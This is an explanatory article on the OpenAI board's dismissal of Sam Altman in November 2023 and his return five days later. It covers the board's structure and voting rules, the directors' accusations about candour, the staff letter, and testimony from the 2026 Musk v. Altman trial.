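# The OpenAI board's firing and reinstatement of Sam Altman in November 2023

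## Who sat on OpenAI's board, and what could it do?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and investors pushed for his return. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

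OpenAI had a reported value of $80 billion at the time, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. A charity controlled the company, so four board members could dismiss its chief executive without consulting investors.

### A charity in control of a company

The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was founded in December 2015. Its founding certificate, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general, irrevocably dedicates its property to charitable purposes, rules out private gain and provides for no stock. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they knew of no legal form that would let them raise the money and keep the mission first. Their solution, according to OpenAI (2019), was a "capped-profit" company underneath the charity. Investors and employees could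 earn a return up to a cap, and everything above it went to the charity. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

In legal form the capped-profit company began as a partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on money but not on decisions. The decisions belonged to the general partner, a company that the charity controlled, as OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 confirms. More layers came later. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a holding company that pooled the stakes of the charity, the employees and the investors and owned most of the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft held a minority economic interest. (OpenAI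 simplified all this in October 2025, with the nonprofit still in control, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced.)

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). The charity took in only $44,485 in revenue in 2022 and held under $19 million in assets.

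Unlike directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors had no shareholders who could vote them out. OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, defined their duty in a sentence Confino quotes: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. The company under the charity also had to follow the charter, and investors and employees signed papers accepting that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The directors were supervised from outside mainly by the state officials who oversee charities, such as the attorney general with whom OpenAI had registered.

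On paper, the board had nearly complete control over OpenAI. It could hire and fire the chief executive, with or without cause, and decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). The investors had leverage outside the legal documents because they could withhold future funding, and Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on.

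OpenAI's directors may have been allowed to hold a financial interest in the company, although Fortune (2023) wrote that none of them could. Under the rule OpenAI announced in 2019, a minority of directors could hold stakes, but only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI's tax return for 2022 suggests that this rule applied. It lists eleven people, nine of them directors, and reports that four of the eleven took part in a scheme that paid them in equity in a related organisation. Since only two of the eleven were not directors, at least two directors must have been in the scheme.

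### The six directors

Three of the six directors in November 2023 were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. Altman, who had earlier run the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was chief executive. Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The board that supervised Altman therefore included two of his subordinates.

The other three directors were independent. They did not work at OpenAI, and the 2022 return shows no pay for any of them. Helen Toner, who joined the board in September 2021, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. She previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since 2018. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief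 technology officer of Facebook, joined in April 2018.

The day after the firing, Loeber argued in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley all had conflicts of interest. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that received most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, had been an OpenAI director until 2021, when he left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start the rival company Anthropic.

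The charge against D'Angelo seems the stronger one, because Poe gave him a direct commercial interest in what OpenAI did. Toner and McCauley shared an outlook on AI and ties to some of the same institutions, which might predict how they would vote but gave them nothing to gain from Altman's removal. Loeber was careful not to accuse anyone of acting on a conflict of interest. The three executives had a closer interest in the company they were supposed to oversee than any of the outsiders did.

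### Three departures and no replacements

At the end of 2022 the board had nine members. Three of them left in the first seven months of 2023.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, was the first to leave. His LinkedIn profile dates his exit to January, but the press didn't report it until March. He said he left because his investments in other companies might create conflicts of interest. A reader commenting on Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, claimed that Altman forced him out. The claim is second-hand, but if it is true, Altman himself helped shrink the board to a size at which he could be outvoted.

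Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, resigned on 23 March without a public explanation. She has several children with Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and was publicly attacking it by early 2023. Observers have linked her resignation to Musk's dispute with the company, which is plausible but still a guess.

Will Hurd had the clearest reason for leaving. A former Republican congressman and CIA officer, he joined the board in May 2021, when OpenAI (2021) said it wanted expertise in public policy. He left on 13 July 2023 to run for president. The charity's certificate forbids it to intervene in any candidate's campaign, so keeping a director who was running for office would at least have been embarrassing. Hurd dropped out of the race in October.

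The board did not fill the empty seats. The delay was unusual, since it had found a new director within about two months of Musk's departure in 2018. The same commenter, citing *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, attributes the delay to a stalemate over candidates. This is plausible because a new director needed the votes of a majority of the existing ones, and a board of six that split evenly could not elect anyone.

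### How many votes it took

The rules for removing a director are in the charity's bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI attached to its registration form. Under them, every director is also a "member" of the corporation, and only the members can elect directors or remove them, with or without cause. Members can act without a meeting or notice if as many of them sign a written consent as would have had to vote for the motion at a meeting with everyone present. A majority of the directors could therefore remove a colleague by signing a document that the colleague had never seen.

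Acting as a board was harder, because a special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's written agreement. Dismissing a chief executive is a board decision. Directors who wanted to act without warning could therefore first sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, and then, as the only directors left, agree unanimously to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

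The bylaws permit that sequence, but the directors may not have followed it. The events of 17 November did not look much like an ordinary board meeting. According to Brockman, as reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), Altman joined a video call at noon with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Brockman learned of his own removal from the board in a separate call shortly afterwards.

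The number of signatures depended on the size of the board.

| Date | Who left | Directors remaining | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | | 9 | 5 |
| January 2023 | Hoffman | 8 | 5 |
| 23 March 2023 | Zilis | 7 | 4 |
| 13 July 2023 | Hurd | 6 | 4 |

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were the four directors who acted, Newsday (2023) reported. Four was a majority on the board of six, but would have been one signature short on the board of nine. The three independent directors made up only half of the six, so they needed one of the executives to join them. Sutskever, who had been waiting for a board on which such a majority was possible, did so.

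Loeber thought the firing less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. On votes alone that is not quite right, because four is also a majority of seven. The threshold fell when Zilis left in March, and Hurd's exit in July did not change it. It would have taken two of the three, both loyal to Altman, to block the removal. (A seventh director might still have talked the others out of it, or warned him.)

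The 2016 text is a good guide to the 2023 rules, but perhaps not an exact one. It caps the board at seven, yet OpenAI named eight directors in its 2019 announcement and nine in its 2022 return, so it had either amended the cap or was ignoring it. The removal rule probably still applied. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 reports that the charity had members with the power to elect directors, and that it had made no significant change to its governing documents since the previous return. But under the certificate of December 2015 the corporation has no members, a conflict that would matter mainly to a director who wanted to fight a removal in court.

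### What the evidence is

The earliest account of the directors' reasons is their own very short public statement. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article, quote its main claim, that after "a deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The statement contains no example, and OpenAI declined to give O'Brien one. The board that took over after the settlement hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. In March 2024 it published a summary of the review's conclusions, but not the full report or the evidence behind them.

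Journalists supplied much of the missing information. In November 2023 they relied heavily on anonymous sources, many of whom had taken a side in the dispute. Later articles and books draw on longer interviews and internal documents, but readers often still have to trust the writer's judgement of who was telling the truth.

The best evidence about the firing came from *Musk v. Altman*, a 2024 lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money. The case was not about the firing, but Altman's honesty was an issue in it, so lawyers questioned most of the people involved in November 2023 under oath. They did so in depositions (interviews before trial) in 2025 and then in court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge was free to reject, found that Musk had brought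 his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict, so the court never decided whether the directors were justified in dismissing Altman.

On who did what in November 2023, the sworn testimony deserves more weight than that month's reporting from anonymous sources, especially where people who ended up on opposite sides tell the same story. The witnesses spoke under their own names and under penalty of perjury, and they faced cross-examination at the trial. But they spoke long after the events and answered only what the lawyers asked, and several had money or a reputation at stake. Musk himself owns a competitor, xAI.

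## Why did the directors remove Sam Altman?

In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published on 17 November, the case against Altman takes up two sentences. Apart from the charge about his candour, the directors wrote that they no longer had confidence in him. The rest is mostly about OpenAI's mission, the appointment of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and Brockman's departure as chair of the board. (Brockman was to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day.)

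"Not consistently candid" can mean anything from lying to habitually leaving things out. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 25 people and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. That afternoon the directors told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, phoned D'Angelo to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said he had not.

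The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" (Fortune, 2023). Lightcap was not a director, so his memo is only indirect evidence of the directors' reasons.

Altman had no warning. The four directors voted to dismiss him on a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of 16 November. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that they also signed a document that day ending his employment and naming Murati as his interim successor. The document is consistent with the bylaws, which allowed action by written consent, but it does not establish whether the four had first removed Altman and Brockman as directors.

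That evening Sutskever texted Altman to arrange the noon call. Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined from his hotel, expecting only Sutskever. When he heard he had been fired, he asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but he changed his mind within hours. According to Brockman's account in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), Sutskever texted him at 12:19 and sent a link to a call four minutes later.

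### From Sutskever's complaint to the vote

Sutskever gave the fullest account of how the directors came to remove Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he said he had been considering the removal for "at least a year". He rejected the word "planning" because removal was not feasible until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

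Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever collected evidence for about a year. That is hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he said that the independent directors asked him for screenshots after he had already discussed Altman with them. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) carries a CNN report that he gathered evidence for "months". The difference matters a little because a year spent secretly building a file would look like a campaign, whereas a year of doubts followed by a request for proof would not.

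Sutskever also had a personal grievance. The Times reported that in October 2023 Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and Sutskever took it as a slight. Its sources said he told several directors he might quit, but his lawyer called that claim "categorically false". Sutskever complained in his deposition that Altman had been telling him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

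He took his concerns to Toner, though the two had had little contact that year. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner said in her own deposition, which the jury watched on video, that this approach was a starting point for the decision. But the independent directors already had their own worries. They had clashed with Altman over who should fill the empty board seats. He had also met investors in the Middle East in September about a project to make AI chips, and the directors suspected that he was not sharing all his plans.

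One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo on Altman only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors also feared that Altman would rally his network against them. That fear was reasonable, since they had four of the six votes and could not lose one, but the secrecy meant that Altman could not answer the memo before they voted. Sutskever later called the process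 "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner's Georgetown think tank published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote on AI and "costly signals". The paper praised Anthropic for holding back a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It was at least awkward for an OpenAI director to praise a rival at her own company's expense, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI's data collection. Altman told Toner by phone that the paper could cause problems. She replied that it was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, and he accepted the offer. He then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her and did not feel they were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

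According to the Times's sources, Altman then called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". This account became one of the most serious charges against Altman, though an OpenAI spokesperson said it "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that this episode alone justified the firing, because a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another is trying to gain control of the people who supervise him. That is a strong argument if the directors' version is accurate. McCauley knew what she had said, and the directors whom Altman called knew what they had heard. Altman could have misreported her views innocently only if he had read far more into one of her remarks than she intended.

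Sutskever testified that he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he discussed Toner's departure with Altman. Asked whether he had supported it, he said, "At least at one point, I expressed support." So one of Altman's fellow directors was open to removing Toner, though apparently not the one Altman had named. The testimony also weakens the theory that the directors dismissed Altman to save Toner's seat, since they could not have done so without Sutskever, who had at one point supported her removal.

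### What the directors accused him of

Several other charges came out later, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One of the better supported accusations against Altman concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both women were in a position to know, though Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink. But they accused Altman of failing to inform the board, which is less serious than giving it false information.

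The charge about the OpenAI Startup Fund comes mainly from Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman. The *Journal* published an excerpt in March 2025. According to *Trial by Fire*, Futurism's summary of her account, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was not paying out to its intended investors. After months of evasive answers, the board discovered that Altman owned the fund himself. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the excerpt, puts the fund's value at $175 million. Altman replied that he did not benefit from it, and that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. He may well be right that he gained nothing, but that does not explain why the directors had to find out about his ownership for themselves.

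Other charges involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body whose job was to review new models before release. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later found that it had approved only one. The directors also learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and that Altman had not told them. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" the test, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for failing to report it.

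Toner could check the number of approvals, but not whether Altman knew his number was wrong. Lopatto (2026), who covered the deposition for The Verge, reports that Toner described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the early reviews were that informal, Altman could have made an honest mistake about what the DSB had approved.

### The GPT-4 Turbo example

One of the memo's accusations can be traced from its source to testimony in court. Sutskever gave it the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He accused Altman of telling Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the DSB to review GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4. According to the memo, Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, had said nothing of the kind.

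Sutskever got the story and the screenshots from Murati. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he conceded that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

Murati supplied some of that knowledge in a deposition that the jury watched in May 2026. She testified that Altman told her the legal department considered a DSB review of a new model unnecessary. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. She had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and had the DSB review the model anyway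 as a precaution.

This supports the memo's main point, but it also means that no unreviewed model reached the public. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, nonetheless told the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's evidence supports only the claim about the false statement. Even there, Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, since Murati was comparing their accounts of the same advice.

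### How much of the memo was first-hand

Much of the rest of the memo concerned Altman's treatment of his executives, and Murati had seen a good deal of this herself. She testified that her concern was about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. When a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always" after a very long pause, according to a reporter's notes in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026).

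Many of these complaints predate both the firing and the lawsuit. Murati set them out in a document dated September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman directly. She complained that "constant panic" over projects, staff and goals was causing "chaos and churn".

But Murati described her criticism as "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", so she may have been less opposed to the idea than she later suggested. The directors seem to have relied heavily on a witness who either did not want Altman removed or would not say publicly that she did.

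Sutskever checked very little of what Murati told him. He wrote in his memo to the directors that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. The memo also suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, other OpenAI employees, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

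Another of Sutskever's examples was not really about dishonesty. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, conditions that Sutskever himself thought unfair.

The memo was a poor investigation. Most of its fifty-two pages of screenshots came through Murati, though they may look like evidence from many people. Her testimony has since confirmed some of the important parts, which the directors could have established in November 2023 by interviewing her, Kwon and a few others. The charges about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and McCauley's supposed wish to remove Toner do not depend on her in the same way.

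### The directors' explanations and Altman's answer

Toner's explanation has become more detailed over time without changing much. In a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, she described the decision as a matter of trust and gave few details. On a podcast in May 2024, she said that executives had shown the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". In her deposition, she said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She added that he had manipulated the board's processes, and that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had added materially to their existing concerns.

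McCauley gave much the same reasons in her deposition. Her "buckets of concerns" were resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She thought such doubts mattered more at OpenAI than they might elsewhere, because the nonprofit board could oversee the company only if its leaders kept the board informed.

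Altman rejected all of this under oath on 12 May 2026, saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board." Molo asked whether he agreed with Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

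When Altman spoke of misunderstandings, he more or less admitted that the directors had sometimes had the wrong idea of what was going on, but he disputes that he intended this. Miscommunication could explain any one of the incidents, and perhaps several. It is less convincing as an explanation for all of them, particularly the Startup Fund, where the directors complained that nobody had told them.

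### Other explanations

While the directors kept quiet, other people offered theories, including one about Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a research project on mathematical reasoning. Press reports soon after the firing suggested that some directors thought Altman had mishandled the safety concerns it raised. Toner and McCauley did not give this as a reason in the testimony that reporters quoted, and Sutskever said he wrote his memo because of Altman's conduct towards colleagues. Murati would also have been an odd choice for interim CEO if the directors were alarmed by a research result, since they said in their announcement that her role already included leading OpenAI's research.

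Another theory was that D'Angelo wanted to protect Quora's chat platform, Poe, but the only evidence for it is his conflict of interest. The other three directors who voted to remove Altman had reasons unrelated to Quora, and Altman later accepted a settlement that kept D'Angelo on the board. D'Angelo's motive could still have mattered, because the removal needed all four votes and he was probably the director who asked Sutskever for screenshots.

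The most popular explanation was a dispute over safety and speed. Fortune reported the day after the firing that anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI and how to limit its potential harm. The Times's sources also said that some directors saw ChatGPT's success as at odds with building safe AI. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive the directors appointed, did favour slower development.

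Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, calls this a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies and attributes the firing to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. The testimony mostly supports him, since Toner and McCauley complained about honesty and oversight, not about the pace of product releases. But he goes too far if he means that safety played no part. Some of the incidents involved safety reviews, and McCauley said the board's oversight was in doubt just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

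## Why was Altman back within five days?

Throughout the week, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody else could overrule them. They reinstated him because OpenAI depended on people who could leave, and by Monday those people could move to Microsoft.

### Friday: no reasons given

On the noon call, Altman objected to both the decision and the way it would be announced. He testified that he warned the directors a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop, according to Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the trial on The Verge. The directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid.

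Brockman resigned within hours. He wrote online that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" and were still trying to work out what had happened. Pachocki, by then director of research, and two other researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned the same day.

At a company-wide meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover, but the directors gave staff no examples of what Altman had done. Field and Lopatto reported in the same live blog that Toner testified the directors had decided without hearing Altman's or Brockman's side, looking at their personnel files, or consulting Microsoft, other investors or customers. Consulting widely would have risked a leak, but because the directors kept the plan secret, nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the firing.

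Altman described the hours that followed as a "fog of war". He said that he went to Brockman's house to look for a way to stabilise OpenAI, and took part in calls with directors about coming back. He was angry at having to "clean up a mess I didn't make". In April 2026, The New Yorker described a better organised effort. It reported that Altman gathered lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, to plan his return, and that Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the directors.

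The directors also handled OpenAI's executives badly. The executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and put it "even more directly than that". Her answer was a defensible reading of the charter, under which the directors owed their duty to humanity rather than the company, but it was a terrible thing to say to people who were deciding whether to stay. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer in this case was "definitely 'No'".

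Toner also felt under pressure. In a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, summarised by Fortune (2023), she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. One of its lawyers had claimed that the directors would be breaching their duties if OpenAI collapsed.

### Saturday: investors and Anthropic

According to press reports, by Saturday Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Microsoft were pushing for Altman's reinstatement. These investors had no votes, but Thrive was leading a planned tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees sell their shares. Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

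The Verge reported that the directors agreed in principle that weekend to resign and let Altman return, but missed the deadline for doing so. That fits a text Altman sent on learning that the directors would not take him back, which asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If the report is right, the directors were wavering well before the staff letter, and much of the argument was about who would replace them.

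The directors were also looking for a way to carry on without Altman. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not name, and that the talks were very brief. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

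After the transcript came out, Toner wrote online that "this part is false", in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She said she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. According to the article, Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested it, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

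So the disagreement is about how much the others liked the idea. In the deposition that the jury watched in 2026, Toner called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", and the directors also discussed making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Sutskever hated the proposal and may have seen a willingness to consider it as support. Even considering it was risky, because Toner's ties to people close to Anthropic had already raised suspicions.

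### Murati changes sides

Murati was the directors' best chance of holding OpenAI together. She ran much of the company, and her complaints and screenshots had helped persuade them to fire Altman. If she had told the staff about her role, the firing would have looked less like a plot by outsiders.

By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, and D'Angelo knew it. When the directors said in a statement that day that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision of the company, she apparently texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Field counted 78 messages between Murati and Altman over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning.

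In one message, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati also told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". This is the best contemporary evidence that fear of Altman controlling powerful AI played a part in their resistance, but it is Murati's summary of their views, sent during the crisis to the man they had dismissed.

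In her deposition, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after Altman's removal, and said she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and did not realise "that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" what they had done, and failed to see that she could do much of that herself.

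Murati defended her actions at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. She said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, and that she had to act quickly once she saw that the decision to fire him could be catastrophic, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). She also claimed to have known at every point that she needed to provide continuity and keep the team together, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. In her deposition, she similarly said that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson and colleagues reported.

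Murati's fear for the company was reasonable, and she may never have wanted her complaints to end in a dismissal. It was also a lot to ask of her to vouch in public for a decision that the directors would not explain themselves. But Toner's criticism has some merit, because Murati knew more than almost anyone about why the directors had acted, and by keeping quiet she made it easier for staff to believe that they had no good reason.

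### Emmett Shear's three days

Late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video streaming service Twitch. Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI had reportedly turned down the job first. Murati told Altman by text, describing Shear as a "rando twitch guy".

To calm everyone down, Shear promised an investigation into the events that led to the firing. According to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023), he also wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would have been crazy to take the job without the directors' support for commercialising OpenAI's models. This was meant to reassure staff and customers that OpenAI would go on selling its products, but it did not explain why Altman had gone.

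The directors had appointed Shear to give OpenAI a fresh start, but within two days he too was demanding a better explanation for Altman's firing. Bloomberg reported that he would not stay unless the directors could set out their reasons in writing. He then worked towards Altman's return, and when the deal was done he wrote that he was glad to have been part of the solution.

Appointing Emmett Shear hurt the directors more than it helped them. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving, and the directors had now removed two chief executives in three days.

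### The staff letter

Within hours of Shear's appointment, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. The staff letter appeared on Monday morning, 20 November. Its signatories threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and all the directors resigned. The board also had to appoint two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, or Will Hurd. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone.

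About 500 people had signed the letter when it became public, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. The final figure usually given is 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 per cent, though Field gives "more than 750". Murati's name came first, and one of the letter's complaints was that the directors had replaced her.

Altman knew in advance about the letter demanding his return and discussed its timing with Murati, the interim chief executive, so it was not a purely spontaneous protest by employees. When he asked her by text whether it was time to send it to the directors, she told him it "wouldn't matter". She described it to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as "our petition". This does not make the signatures insincere, but it means Altman and Murati were treating the letter as a bargaining tool.

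People have suggested several motives for signing, and most employees probably had more than one.

At least some employees were loyal to Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before there was a letter to sign or a Microsoft job to go to. Over the weekend, hundreds of employees posted hearts in support of Altman or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", though that sentence is at least as much about colleagues as about him.

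Fear for the company explains more of the signatures. It is the motive Murati gave under oath, and employees could share it without believing that Altman had been honest. They could see their managers leaving, and the directors had given them no reason to think the disruption was worth it. Employees who only wanted OpenAI to survive had a reason to sign, because Altman's return was the quickest way to save it.

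The evidence that the tender offer motivated employees to sign the letter threatening to move to Microsoft is circumstantial but strong. They stood to make a lot of money from the offer, the firing had put it at risk, and it went ahead after Altman came back. Moving to Microsoft would not have saved the sale, so anyone who signed for the money needed the threat to work and had little reason to carry it out. It is therefore uncertain how many would have left, but the directors could hardly risk testing the threat.

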